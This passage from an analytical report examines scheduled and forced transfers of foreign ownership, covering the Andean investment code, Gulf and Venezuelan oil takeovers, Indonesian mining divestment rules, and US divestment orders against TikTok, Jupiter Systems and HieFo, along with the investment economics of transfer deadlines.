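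Investment clearly did not stop. Tironi also said it was certain that the code had not slowed investment, but his figures can't show this, because nobody knows how fast investment would have grown without the code. Ecuador had just discovered oil and was attracting investors to almost every sector, while Peru and Chile went through political upheavals unrelated to the code. Tironi acknowledged these problems and called a full assessment premature.

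Another of Tironi's series shows that American companies' spending on plant and equipment in the group rose about 11%, from an average of $114 million a year in 1967–70 to $127 million in 1971–74. American consumer prices averaged about 22% higher in the second period, so real spending fell. The companies planned to spend about $170 million a year in 1975 and 1976, which after inflation would only have returned spending to roughly its 1967–70 level. He notes that American investors disliked the code more than European and Japanese investors did and invested less, so American figures may understate the total.

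His data also stop early. By 1975 an existing company needed only 15% domestic ownership, and the 45% step was still several years away. A company could comply for the time being and put off deciding whether to give up its majority.

Tironi believes that investors can live with strict rules more easily than with rules that might change, and the timing of investment fits this view. American investment paused in Colombia in 1971–72 and in Venezuela in 1972–73, while companies waited to learn whether the code would apply, and then recovered. Chile approved about $70 million of foreign investment in manufacturing between late 1973 and the end of 1975, nearly $40 million of it in the last three months, after the government had agreed to respect the code's main provisions. Approved projects don't always go ahead, though, and some of this investment came from old companies making up for earlier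 years of low investment.

### Two replacements

Tironi expected the code to outlast ordinary investment laws because it was an international agreement. It had already survived several changes of government, including some between bitter opponents. In 1976, however, the members raised the limit on the profits a company could send home each year from 14% of its investment to 20%. They did not change the conversion timetable.

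The 15-year deadline for existing companies, counted from June 1971, fell in June 1986. Eleven months later, the Comisión del Acuerdo de Cartagena's *Decision 220* (1987) doubled the period to 30 years and lengthened it to 37 in Bolivia and Ecuador. The period now began when a company signed its agreement, which it could do at any time. Companies with existing agreements could ask for the longer period or for cancellation. New foreign companies now had to commit to selling only if they wanted the lower tariffs, which made conversion as voluntary as Tironi had described it.

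The longer timetable lasted less than four years. In November 1990 the Andean presidents agreed to remove obstacles to foreign investment. In March 1991, about three months before the original 20-year deadline in Bolivia and Ecuador, *Decision 291* of the Commission of the Cartagena Agreement dropped the conversion requirement. Foreign companies could have the lower tariffs if their goods met the ordinary rules of origin, and companies with conversion agreements could ask to have those agreements set aside.

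Part of the problem was that the penalty, losing the lower tariffs, hurt a company only if it exported to its neighbours, and the common market developed slowly. Tironi complained as early as 1976 that governments tended to neglect the common external tariff and the joint industrial programmes that were meant to accompany the code. Governments also came to need investors more. After the debt crisis of 1982, foreign banks cut their lending to Latin America, and direct investment was one of the few other sources of foreign money, so governments had little reason to punish a foreign factory for missing a deadline.

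### Gulf oil overtakes its schedule

The Gulf governments negotiated their timetable with the oil companies, but they backed their demands with a threat. Western companies, mostly American or British, produced the oil in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Abu Dhabi and Qatar under concessions that had many years left to run. In early 1972 the Saudi oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, demanded a share of the concessions on behalf of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC).

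GAO's *Issues Related To Foreign Sources Of Oil For The United States* (1974), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the talks. The companies called the demand confiscatory, and Yamani replied that governments would legislate if the companies refused to negotiate. The companies then offered a partnership in undeveloped oilfields, but the governments rejected the offer. In March 1972 the companies accepted 20% state participation in principle. By the end of May OPEC was pressing them to accept an eventual 51%.

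The two sides initialled an agreement in New York on 5 October and signed it on 20 December. Each state would take 25% at once, and its share would rise in steps to 51% by 1983. According to Resources' *International Oil*, written soon afterward, compensation was based on the book value of the assets, with some allowance for inflation but none for the profits the companies would lose. The companies would buy back as much of a state's share of the oil as it wanted to sell them, because the states had little experience of marketing it. The companies would also keep control of decisions as long as the state held less than 51%.

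American officials thought the companies had done reasonably well. Irwin, in *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Irwin to President Nixon*, called the compensation "not generous" but not confiscatory. He also saw a danger in Libya, which had just obtained an immediate half share from the Italian company ENI, with compensation at net book value, and was demanding the same from an American company, Bunker Hunt.

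Saudi Arabia and its neighbours had agreed to wait until 1983 for majority ownership, but within a year Libya had taken majority stakes. GAO reports that Libya fully nationalised one American company in early 1973 and agreed with two others in mid-1973 to take 51% of their holdings immediately. In September it announced that it was taking 51% of five more.

Oil companies called this "leapfrogging", because each government's deal became the minimum for the next. Dowell's *Intelligence Note Prepared in the Bureau of Intelligence and Research* describes how it affected Iran. Yamani boasted that his agreement was four times better than the Shah's, and Iran demanded changes to terms it had accepted only that spring. The companies calculated that Iran would earn more under its own deal until 1985 and less from 1986 to 1994. These figures did not persuade Iran, partly because they counted a new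 refinery as a benefit.

The October 1973 war and the Arab oil embargo gave the governments far more bargaining power. Scuka (1974), in *O.P.E.C. Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries*, reports that the price at which producing companies transferred crude oil to refineries tripled between October and December. Additional shares of a concession became more valuable, but governments that paid book value did not have to pay much more for them, because book value was based on the cost of old wells and pipelines, which had not tripled.

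By the summer of 1974, Scuka writes, the original agreements were "almost in total disarray". Some governments owned 60% of the operating companies' assets, and others were negotiating to take everything and hire the companies back under service contracts. Abu Dhabi took 60% of its two main oil companies that year, according to *Abu Dhabi oil deal*, an October 1974 newspaper report in Papers Past. Saudi Arabia bought 25% of Aramco, its main producer, in January 1973 and raised its share to 60% in 1974. According to Aramco World's *A Kingdom and a Company*, it reached 100% in 1980, three years before it was due to have a bare majority. Kuwait completed its takeover in 1975 and Qatar in 1977, while Abu Dhabi stayed at 60%.

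The governments also used a legal argument, the doctrine of changing circumstances, to reopen their agreements. According to Scuka, this meant in practice telling a company to renegotiate if it wanted to keep operating. An agreement gives an owner little protection if the government can reopen it whenever its position improves, however carefully the two sides set out the steps. The participation agreement was itself an example. In early 1971 the Gulf states promised five years of stable terms in a deal on taxes and prices. A year later they demanded shares, which the State Department believed broke that promise.

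### Indonesia's moving deadline

Indonesia has both lengthened and shortened its deadlines. In 1994 it relaxed its general rules on foreign ownership. Foreigners could own all of a company in most sectors, provided they sold some shares to Indonesians within 15 years of starting commercial production. They did not have to sell a majority.

Indonesia's government restored the requirement for majority domestic ownership of mining companies in 2012. According to Out-Law News' *Indonesia to limit foreign ownership stake in mines at 49%*, the previous limit on foreign ownership was 80%. Under the new decree, Indonesians had to hold 20% of a mining company by its sixth year of production, 30% by the seventh, 37% by the eighth, 44% by the ninth and 51% by the tenth. The mining minister, Jero Wacik, said new investments would be simple but existing ones would need renegotiation. The largest transfer,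 at Freeport's Grasberg mine, came from a separate negotiation.

The tenth-year deadline stayed in place through several revisions. According to the IEA's *MEMR Regulation No. 43/2018* (2025), ministerial rules from 2018 kept the deadline but let companies comply by issuing new shares. The rules also dropped the tender requirement, so companies could make direct offers to eligible Indonesian buyers.

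In September 2021 the government slowed the timetable. The first sale now comes much later and covers 5% of the shares, down from 20%, according to Allen & Overy's *Divestment obligation to be relaxed*. The earliest deadline for reaching 51% domestic ownership is 15 years, for a simple open-pit mine. The latest is 25 years, for an underground mine with its own processing plant, according to Nurmansyah, Hadhi and colleagues (2026) in *Mining 2026*.

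The longer periods make some economic sense, since underground mines and smelters generally cost more and take longer to pay for themselves. They also fit Indonesia's policy of having companies refine metal in the country, which is why it bans the export of raw ore. A mine with a processing plant gets about five more years of foreign majority ownership than a similar mine without one. But by year 25, a foreign owner may already have mined much of the best ore.

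Changing the timetable partway through can reward companies for delay. For example, if an open-pit mine without a processing plant started production in January 2014, the 2012 steps required Indonesians to hold 30% of it by 2020, 37% by 2021 and 51% by 2023. If the 2021 schedule applied to the mine, the owner first had to sell 5% in 2023, and the 51% deadline moved to 2028. An owner that had obeyed the old rules would have sold about a third of the company by the time the rules changed, while one that had stalled could still own all of it. Other mine owners might reasonably conclude that they would benefit from delaying too.

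Under the current rules, a company that has sold the required shares can't later raise new capital in a way that takes the domestic share back below the minimum. Without this rule, a foreign parent could sell 51%, put in more money the following year and regain its majority.

Indonesia may soon tighten its terms again. The Straits Times' *Indonesia President Prabowo orders greater share of mining benefits for the state* (2026) reported that on 14 November 2026 President Prabowo Subianto said at least 70% of the benefits from all mining permits must go to the state, which should control the shares if necessary. Nine days later his energy minister, Bahlil Lahadalia, said the government was weighing a 70% equity stake against a larger share of revenue. He promised to honour existing contracts and apply any ownership change only to future agreements, according to The Business Times' *Indonesia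 eyes 70% share of mining benefits through equity or revenue*. The government had not yet decided. If revenue is the main aim, changing royalties or taxes could achieve it without transferring any shares.

### Planned and actual dates

The dates below are for domestic owners to reach 51%. The Andean ones assume that the clock started in June 1971.

| Timetable | Planned date | What happened | Result |
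|---|---|---|---|
| Andean code, existing companies in Colombia, Chile and Peru | June 1986 | Chile left in 1976, and the others changed the deadline in May 1987 | Extended to 30 years, then dropped in 1991 |
| Andean code, existing companies in Bolivia and Ecuador | June 1991 | Members extended the period in 1987 and ended the duty in March 1991 | Dropped three months before the original deadline |
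| Saudi Arabia | 1983 | State held 60% in 1974 and 100% in 1980 | Majority about nine years early |
| Kuwait and Qatar | 1983 | Both states held 60% in 1974 and 100% by 1977 | Majority about nine years early |
| Abu Dhabi | 1983 | State held 60% in 1974 | Majority about nine years early, with foreign partners keeping 40% |
| Indonesian mining, 2012 steps | Tenth year of production | Government replaced the steps in 2021 | Deadline moved to year 15 to 25 |
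| Indonesian mining, 2021 steps | Year 15 to 25 of production | Rules still in force in December 2026 | President seeking 70% of mining benefits for the state |

Bargaining power explains much of the difference between the Andes and the Gulf. The Andean governments wanted factories that investors could build elsewhere, and they wanted them more as their debts grew. The Gulf governments had oil in quantities the companies could not find elsewhere, and its price was rising. Venezuela likewise took over its oil concessions early, in 1976, although its 1971 reversion law had scheduled most of them to pass to the state from 1983.

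These famous cases are not a random sample, however. Oil takeovers get attention because they affected the whole world economy. People remember India's 40% limit on foreign ownership largely because IBM and Coca-Cola left, although many other companies stayed and sold shares. Historians are much less likely to write about a medium-sized manufacturer that quietly sold 51% to a local family or got an extension.

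Stephen Kobrin, an American scholar of business and politics, made the best-known broader count. He found 511 acts of forced divestment in 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976, affecting 1,535 foreign-owned firms. He counted all takings in the same industry, country and year as a single act. He included formal expropriation, forced sales, contract renegotiations that transferred ownership, and takeovers by officials or private groups without legal authority. The number of acts peaked in 1975 and had fallen steeply by the end of the decade.

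Kobrin's data help correct the impression left by the famous cases, but they can't show how often step timetables succeed. His total mixes gradual transfers with sudden seizures. It also counts only transfers that took place, so it would omit companies whose governments dropped the deadline and investors that stayed away because of the timetable. Calculating a success rate would require a list of every company subject to a timetable on the day it began, and a record of what happened to each, including those that closed, left or won an exemption.

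## How a deadline changes investment before it arrives

A transfer deadline can change how much a foreign owner spends on an asset years before ownership changes. The owner has less reason to fund work that would pay off mainly after the deadline, or to stay in the country at all.

### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, an American economist, described the underlying problem in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay* and called it the "obsolescing bargain". Before a company invests, the host government has to offer good terms, because the company can still take its money elsewhere. Once the company has dug a mine or laid a pipeline, it can't take them away. Its assets become hostages, as Eden, Lenway and colleagues (2009) summarize it, and the government can demand more.

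The theory fits factories less well than mines and oilfields. Kobrin, who counted the forced divestments, also studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries, in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*. Bargaining power affected the terms the subsidiaries got, but it did not inherently shift toward the host country over time. A manufacturer that keeps introducing new products retains some bargaining power because it can withhold them.

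Vernon's theory concerns demands that may never come. *I'll Pay You Later* (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2023) cites Kobrin's figure that developing countries took fewer than 5% of their foreign-owned firms, even during the wave of expropriations around 1970. A timed transfer replaces that risk with a known date, so the owner can work out what it will lose.

### What the date costs the owner

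Suppose an asset earns a yearly profit p for N years, and the owner must give up a share s of it at the end of year T in return for a payment P. The discount rate is r, and PV stands for present value, which is what future income is worth today. An owner who cares only about money will invest a cost I only if

PV(p, years 1 to T) + (1 − s) × PV(p, years T+1 to N) + P/(1 + r)^T ≥ I

The owner collects all the profit until the transfer and its remaining share afterward, plus the payment.

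Take a factory that costs $300 million to build and earns $60 million a year for ten years. At a discount rate of 10%, different terms have these results:

| Terms of transfer | Value to the owner today | Does the owner build? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $369 million | Yes |
| 51% after year four, unpaid | $278 million | No |
| 51% after year four, for $33 million | $300 million | Just breaks even |
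| 51% after year four, for $133 million | $369 million | Yes |
| 51% after year six, unpaid | $314 million | Yes |

The fair value of the 51% stake in year four is about $133 million, but the government could in theory pay a quarter of that and still get its factory. In practice the owner would want more, because at that price it would only break even, earning the same 10% it could get elsewhere. If the owner sees only an even chance of being paid, the promised break-even payment must double to about $65 million.

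A low fixed payment also doesn't encourage later investment. For example, at the end of year three, the owner could buy a $60 million machine that adds $20 million a year to profits for the remaining seven years. The extra profit is worth $97 million at that point. But the owner would receive all of it for only one year and 49% of it for the other six. That share is worth $57 million, less than the machine costs, so the owner doesn't buy the machine. If the sale price reflected the factory's market value, the machine would raise that price enough to make the purchase worthwhile. The problem is smaller for equipment that wears out before the deadline, as many AI chips would under a long timetable.

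A deadline can speed up oil production as well as discourage investment. *Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of "News"* (Çakır Melek, 2014) gives the example of a company that has 100 barrels in the ground and would normally pump 10 a year. If the company expects to lose its rights after two years, it pumps more than 10 in each year, because it gets nothing for the oil it leaves behind. It also has little reason to look for more oil.

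### Venezuela before the takeover

Under a 1943 law, foreign oil companies in Venezuela accepted higher taxes in return for new 40-year concessions, most of which would expire from 1983 onward. The Hydrocarbons Reversion Law of July 1971 kept that date but increased what the state would receive without payment. According to the CIA intelligence memorandum *Venezuela* (1972), the law added pipelines, refineries and office buildings outside the concession areas.

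The figures below, mainly from Çakır Melek and the CIA, show that much of the industry's decline came before the 1971 law. This is evidence against the law having caused the decline.

| Measure | Before the 1971 law | From the law to nationalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | Fell more than 70% from 1958 to 1961 | Stayed low until 1975 |
| Wells drilled in search of new fields | 73 in 1959, 1 in 1970 | Stayed low |
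| All wells drilled | Fell sharply in 1957 and stayed low | Fell 53% from 1971 to 1975 |
| Oil output | Rose to 3.7 million barrels a day in 1970 | Fell to 2.3 million by 1975 |
| Government's share of oil profits | 52% in 1957, 78% in 1970 | About 85% in 1971, with 90% expected for 1972 |

From the early 1960s the companies pumped more oil each year than they added to reserves, as an owner with little time left would. But the expiry date alone gave them little reason to cut their spending in 1958, when they still had 25 years left. At a discount rate of 10%, a permanent income that starts in 25 years is worth only 9% of one that starts now. By 1971, with 12 years left, the figure was 32%.

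That year, after the fall of the dictatorship, the government also raised taxes by decree and announced that it would grant no more concessions. According to Croft and Stauffer's *Oil, gas potential seen on 10 Venezuelan blocks*, it offered no new land for exploration until 1995. Venezuelan oil also cost more to produce, at about 51 cents a barrel in 1972 compared with 12 cents in the Persian Gulf. The country's share of world oil exports fell from a third to about 14% during the 1960s.

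Portillo (2016), in *Oil nationalisations as protracted affairs*, argues that when the government stopped granting new concessions, the companies took this as early notice of a takeover. He estimates the gap between the price of a barrel and the cost of producing one more. A company that expects to lose its oil soon has no reason to save it for later, so it should increase production until that gap closes. Portillo finds that after 1958 the companies began to act as if they had much less time left. His explanation is plausible, because a government that refused new concessions was unlikely to renew old ones. But the tax increase came in the same year, which makes it hard to separate fear of a takeover from a response to lower profits.

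The companies' first reaction to the 1971 law was also milder than the theory predicts. They challenged it in court, but between July and September Shell, Occidental and Mobil signed contracts to develop new fields at a cost of about $200 million. President Rafael Caldera had privately promised to apply the law reasonably. The CIA reported that most foreign companies stayed confident until December, when Caldera decreed minimum export levels and raised the values on which the government taxed oil.

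The fall in Venezuelan drilling after 1971 is better evidence that the approaching takeover mattered, because oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973–74 and American companies drilled more at home. But taxes took most of the gain from higher prices in Venezuela. Saudi Arabia was taking over its main producer in the same years, yet its output rose 167% between 1970 and 1980. Saudi oil was much cheaper to produce, though, and the American partners kept running the fields.

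Venezuela took over its oil industry on 1 January 1976, seven years before the companies' assets were due to revert to the state in 1983. A government commission on bringing the reversion forward delivered a draft law in December 1974, according to Caracas Chronicles' *How the Oil Debate Changed Venezuela After August 29, 1975* (2018), and Congress passed the nationalisation law the following August. In 1972 the CIA had thought that the scheduled date would weaken the political case for immediate nationalisation, since the state would own everything in a decade anyway, and it may have done so for a while. The companies received between $1.0 billion and $1.3 billion, depending on the account, under a law that capped payment at the net book value of their assets.

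Çakır Melek used a model of the industry to estimate the cost of the long warning. In the model, companies learn in 1961 that a takeover will begin in 1968, so they cut exploration and let foreign specialists go. The industry's long-run profits fall from 100 to 35. If the takeover comes without warning, activity drops more sharply at first, but profits settle at 43 because the companies have not spent years cutting back.

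The model is weak support for sudden seizure. It holds the oil price constant, even though the actual price rose enormously, and Portillo objects that it doesn't explain how the companies got the news in 1961. It also covers only one industry in one country, but a government that seized its oilfields without warning would make investors in its mines and factories expect the same.

### Ways to keep the owner investing

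A government can promise to pay for recent investment. If it paid the factory owner 51% of the unused cost of the $60 million machine, the purchase would become worthwhile. Payment based on cost works less well for exploration. A well that costs $5 million might reveal a field worth $500 million, but an owner who will get back only part of the $5 million has little reason to drill it shortly before the deadline. Paying market value solves that problem but gives the owner and the government more to dispute. Either way, the owner must rely on a future government to pay, and a guarantee to refund costs can tempt the owner to buy equipment that the asset doesn't need.

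Work obligations require the owner to drill a certain number of wells or spend a certain amount. Venezuela's 1971 law let the government regulate drilling and exploration, and cancel the concessions of companies that disobeyed. Drilling fell by half anyway. Cancellation is a weak threat against a company that expects to lose its concession soon, and it was risky for a government that got about 60% of its revenue from the oil companies. A company can also meet a quota by drilling cheap wells in unpromising places. The export minimums of December 1971 rewarded companies for pumping existing oil but did nothing to make them find more. Creole, the largest producer, said almost at once that it would ignore the minimums and refuse to pay the penalties.

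Extending the licence gives the owner more time to earn back its money. Venezuela's 1943 law did this, and the industry expanded until 1958. Freeport also got longer mining rights when it gave up its majority in Indonesia. But the same problem returns as the new date approaches, and an owner that expects to win an extension may hold back investment to get one. Oil companies have also held back investment to change other terms. *The Retreat from Oil Nationalism in Ecuador* describes how Texaco and Gulf resumed normal exports in the mid-1970s after a government concession but continued an investment boycott to win further cuts in taxes and costs.

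State inspectors can check that the owner is maintaining the asset. Venezuela combined inspection with a deposit. Each year the companies had to set aside 10% of their depreciation allowances. They estimated the deposit at up to $45 million, or about 11% of their 1970 earnings. When a concession expired, the state would use the money to repair or replace equipment in "poor" condition and refund the rest. The law did not define "poor", so the companies couldn't tell how much they would get back, and a deposit gives a company no reason to maintain its equipment if it expects to lose the money regardless. Inspectors are also less likely to notice an unexplored but promising field than a rusting pump.

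### Expropriation risk in other oilfields

*Ownership Risk and the Use of Common-Pool Natural Resources* acknowledges mixed evidence for economists' long-standing assumption that owners at risk of losing a resource extract it too fast. Deacon and Bohn (2000), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, compared countries by type of government and political instability and found that insecure ownership sometimes slows the use of a resource. Extracting oil, for example, takes expensive equipment, and an owner who fears losing that equipment may never install it.

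*The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement*, a January 2026 draft by Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, is the most detailed recent study. Until the late 1960s, American, British and French oil companies could expect their governments to defend their contracts by force if necessary. Military interventions by the three countries then fell from about 2.4 a year to one, with the break in 1967. The study compares these companies with others from rich countries before and after the change, across 7,450 oil and gas fields in places with strong and weak legal institutions.

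For each field, the economists measured how many years it took to produce 66% of the oil it pumped in its first 35 years. After the change, the American, British and French companies took two to four years longer in countries with weak institutions. The delay cost each host country more than $1 billion a year in revenue, but governments increased their share of the profits by 20 percentage points, which left them better off overall. The sample includes only fields that produced oil at a profit, so it doesn't measure how many projects companies abandoned.

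The slower development of these fields is consistent with the fast pumping in Venezuela, because companies there were emptying fields they had already paid to develop, while the 2026 study measures how quickly companies developed new ones. Paltseva and colleagues think companies delayed on purpose, so that the government always had more to gain from future taxes than from seizing the field. A fixed transfer date weakens that strategy. Just before the owner loses everything, it has no future taxes left to offer, and if both sides know this, the promise of future taxes is less convincing in earlier years too. An owner that will keep 49% and go on investing still has something to offer.

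A larger scheduled payment to the state may even encourage investment. *Taxing Capital to Protect It* (2026) models an authority that announces a tax and an executive that may later seize what is left. A higher tax leaves less to seize, which lowers the risk of seizure. Investment rises if that lower risk is worth more to investors than the extra tax. A government could similarly argue that a 51% transfer makes the other 49% safer. But the model assumes that the executive can't change the announced tax. In Venezuela, the government raised its share of oil profits to more than 80% and still took the companies seven years early.

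## Orders to sell by a fixed date

A fixed-date sale order usually gives the owner months to sell, so the asset has less time to run down than under a timetable that works in steps. Completing the sale is harder. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, closed its American deal a year after the legal deadline. The Chinese owner of Jupiter Systems, a small Californian company, had 120 days to sell it but still had not done so after 13 months.

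### From a finding of risk to a sale

In the United States, the process starts when officials find that a foreign owner could use an asset to harm national security, even if they have no evidence that it has done so. According to Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026), the court in the Jupiter case held that the risk came from the owner's control of the company, whether or not the owner had misbehaved.

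If CFIUS and the owner can't agree on safeguards or a voluntary sale, the President can issue an order that lists what the owner must give up and sets a deadline. Some restrictions start at once. For example, Jupiter's owner, Suirui, lost access to the company's source code, technical information, computer systems and American premises, as Freshfields explains. The order against HieFo, which had bought a chip business from EMCORE, barred outsiders from the technology but let HieFo's staff keep using it, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders HieFo Corporation To Divest EMCORE Corporation Chip And Wafer* (2026). The staff needed that access to run the business, but it meant that much of the risk remained until a sale.

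The owner then finds a buyer and gives CFIUS the buyer's name. CFIUS has 30 days to object, so an owner with 120 days needs a buyer by about day 90. After the sale, the owner may have to prove that it kept nothing. The White House's *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of Emcore Corporation by HieFo Corporation* requires HieFo to certify that it has destroyed or transferred every copy of the intellectual property, and CFIUS can order an audit. If the deadline passes without a sale, CFIUS can extend it or the government can go to court.

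Of the 347 transactions that CFIUS reviewed or assessed in 2025, two led to presidential orders to sell, according to National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report*. Owners who accept CFIUS's terms can sell without a public order, and Freshfields thinks such sales are usually faster and better for the company's value. Difficult cases are therefore overrepresented among the public orders.

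### The TikTok law

TikTok's recommendation algorithm picks short videos for each user based on what they have watched before. By 2024 the app had about 170 million American users. Officials feared that China could make ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, hand over users' data or change the algorithm to promote some topics and bury others. Trump had ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operations in 2020, but the Biden administration did not enforce the order.

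Congress then passed a law that named ByteDance and TikTok. President Biden signed it on 24 April 2024, giving ByteDance 270 days, until 19 January 2025, to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the market. The President could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that there was a path to a sale, significant progress toward it and binding agreements to carry it out.

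Only a "qualified divestiture" would satisfy the law, and the President had to determine that a deal met two tests. First, no foreign adversary could still control the app. Under the law, a company is under such control if people or firms based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea own at least 20% of it, directly or indirectly, or direct it in some other way. Second, the deal had to rule out any "operational relationship" after the sale between the American business and its former Chinese affiliates, including cooperation on running a recommendation algorithm and agreements to share data.

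The law threatened companies that distribute or host TikTok, such as Apple, Google and Oracle, with fines of up to $5,000 for each American user who could reach the app because of them. With 170 million users, the maximum was $850 billion. A court was unlikely to impose that much, but even 1% of it would have been a strong reason to obey.

TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users argued that the law violated freedom of speech. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline. The justices assumed that the law affected speech but treated it as neutral toward what people said on the app. The government therefore had to show that the law served an important interest and did not restrict much more speech than necessary. The Court found that preventing China from collecting the data of 170 million users met this test. TikTok had proposed safeguards that would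 have let ByteDance keep the app, but the Court deferred to the government's view that they would not work.

The Court did not decide whether fear of Chinese influence over the algorithm could have justified the law by itself, because it found that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. The Court ruled that the government could force a sale but gave little guidance on how completely ByteDance had to give up the algorithm.

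### A deadline that moved five times

TikTok shut down in the United States on the evening of 18 January 2025. It came back the next day, after President-elect Trump promised not to enforce the law. Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores until 13 February.

On the first day of his second term, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. Orders in April, June and mid-September moved the date to 19 June, 17 September and 16 December. None of these orders used the 90-day extension that the law allowed, which required binding agreements that did not exist when the original deadline passed. The Attorney General assured the technology companies in writing that they faced no liability. Nobody blocked the orders, although many lawyers doubted that a President could suspend an Act of Congress in this way.

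American and Chinese negotiators agreed on the outline of a TikTok deal in September 2025. On 25 September, Trump declared that it would be a qualified divestiture and gave the parties another 120 days, until 23 January 2026. The parties closed the deal on 22 January, as Axios reported in *TikTok divestiture deal closes*. Both governments had approved it, according to *TikTok launches joint venture to maintain US operations* (So, 2026).

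### What ByteDance sold and what it kept

The deal created a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture. The American software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX each hold 15%. ByteDance holds 19.9%, and affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors own 30.1%, according to Caixin Global (2026). The remaining 5% belongs to other new investors, including the family office of the computer maker Michael Dell.

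ByteDance is the largest single shareholder, with a stake just below the law's 20% limit. The limit applies to Chinese owners' combined stakes, including indirect ones. If Chinese investors held another 0.1% of the venture through one of the other shareholders, the total would reach 20%.

Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* describes a seven-member board with an American majority. One member is Shou Chew, who still runs TikTok worldwide. The venture's chief executive and head of security also came from TikTok.

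The venture controls American users' data, which it keeps on Oracle's servers. It also decides what content to remove and checks the app's source code with Oracle's help. ByteDance kept most of the commercial business. According to a letter from Chew to staff, reported in EqualOcean's *TikTok CEO Updates U.S. Operations, Announces New Data Security Joint Venture*, a wholly owned ByteDance company runs advertising and online shopping in the United States. That company also connects the American app to the rest of TikTok, so Americans can still watch foreign videos and reach viewers abroad.

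Axios reported a valuation of about $14 billion for TikTok's American business and called it extremely low, because analysts estimate that TikTok earns about that much from American advertising every year. The comparison may be misleading, since the venture doesn't run the advertising and its value depends on how much of that money it receives.

### The licensed algorithm

ByteDance still owns the algorithm's intellectual property and licenses it to the venture for a fee, according to Chew's letter. The announcement at closing was less clear about ownership, as Trivium China (2026) noted, but press reports continued to describe a licence.

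A recommendation system consists of code and a large set of numbers learned from users' behaviour. The venture promises to retrain the algorithm on American data, which should replace or adjust those numbers. If someone in China had tuned the old numbers to favour certain videos, retraining could remove the bias. Retraining would not remove a flaw hidden in the code, so the venture also has to review the code.

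The government argues that control matters more than ownership of the intellectual property. In his September order, Trump reasoned that the venture would control the algorithm's operation, while American security partners would monitor software updates and data flows. On this view, ByteDance licenses the algorithm and the venture runs it, so the two don't cooperate on its operation. Congress also left it to the President to decide whether a deal qualified.

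Critics reply that the law bans "any cooperation" on operating the algorithm, and that a continuing licence with a fee looks like cooperation. Asia Tech Review's *TikTok US deal looks like a major win for ByteDance* points out that the venture is retraining a system built on TikTok's existing code. Fortune (2026) compares the deal to a plan ByteDance proposed years earlier, which also relied on Oracle to store the data and inspect the code. The Biden administration rejected that plan and told the courts in 2024 that Oracle would need about three years to review TikTok's roughly two billion lines of code.

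The new arrangement goes further than the old plan because ByteDance no longer owns most of the company that controls the data and moderates content. But checking the code is no easier for Oracle than it was before.

Whether the licence breaks the law depends on how it works in practice, which the published terms don't make clear. If ByteDance handed over one copy of the code and the venture's engineers maintain it themselves, the government's reading is reasonable. The American version would then fall behind ByteDance's own unless the engineers could match ByteDance's improvements. If ByteDance keeps supplying updates, that seems to be cooperation.

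The rest of the deal may be harder to defend than the licence. A ByteDance subsidiary sells the advertising on the app that the venture runs, and manages the app's connection with TikTok abroad. The subsidiary could hardly do this without some operational relationship with the venture, which the law required the President to rule out. A court may never decide the question, because ByteDance, the investors and the app stores all want the deal to stand.

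### Jupiter Systems

Jupiter makes processors that combine many video feeds on wall-sized screens, and every branch of the American military has bought its products. Suirui, a Beijing company that makes video-conferencing software, bought Jupiter in February 2020 for $7.5 million, according to The Wire China's *Behind the Screens* (2026). The two companies did not report the deal to CFIUS, which contacted them in March 2024.

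*United States of America v. Suirui Group Co., Ltd* (2026), the Department of Justice's complaint, describes what followed. The companies took until October to file a formal notice. CFIUS warned that someone could tamper with Jupiter's products to steal data or disable critical systems. Suirui rejected the safeguards CFIUS proposed and later refused to give up Jupiter voluntarily. On 8 July 2025, Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter within 120 days.

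In September Suirui asked for 90 more days and received 60. In January 2026 officials moved the deadline again, to 3 February. They said they would consider a further extension only if Suirui produced full written terms for a sale by 20 January. Suirui missed both dates, and the government sued on 9 February. The Congressional Research Service notes that this was the first time the Justice Department had asked a court to enforce a presidential order under section 721.

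Suirui said it was willing to sell on reasonable terms but needed the Chinese government's approval. Its founder, Shu Cheng, had told American officials in December that after every meeting with them, the company reported to the Chinese authorities. Freshfields reports that the judge, Amir Ali, treated the missed deadlines, the limits Suirui placed on possible buyers and its coordination with China as evidence that the company had not seriously tried to sell.

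On 26 May 2026, 322 days after the original order, Ali put Jupiter under a receiver, an outside manager who answers to the court. Suirui remained the owner but lost operational control, which it would have kept if Ali had only monitored it or given it more time. The two companies appealed, and on 3 June Ali refused to suspend the receivership during the appeal.

On 17 June the receiver reported that Jupiter's cash would last only until the middle of July. By 9 August, according to The Wire China's *Jupiter's Descent* (2026), Jupiter was close to bankruptcy, and the only rescue offer had come from Suirui. The military could lose a supplier it has used for more than 20 years. The Army alone uses Jupiter's software in 40 systems.

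Jupiter's trouble probably has other causes besides the order. Its annual revenue peaked at about $26 million in the early 2010s, long before Suirui bought it. But Freshfields thinks the failure to sell voluntarily made its finances worse, and a lawsuit over who owns a company is likely to deter customers as well as buyers. Loyaan Egal, a lawyer quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Jupiter's Descent* (2026), observed that the first case is rarely the quickest. Later cases may go faster now that a court has shown how it will handle one.

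### HieFo and EMCORE's chips

HieFo's purchase was even smaller, at roughly $3 million, including $1 million in liabilities that it took over. The EMCORE business it bought makes indium phosphide chips, which send and receive light signals in fibre-optic equipment. CFIUS was concerned that the Chinese citizen who controlled HieFo might gain access to valuable know-how, and that the company might divert the supply of chips away from the United States.

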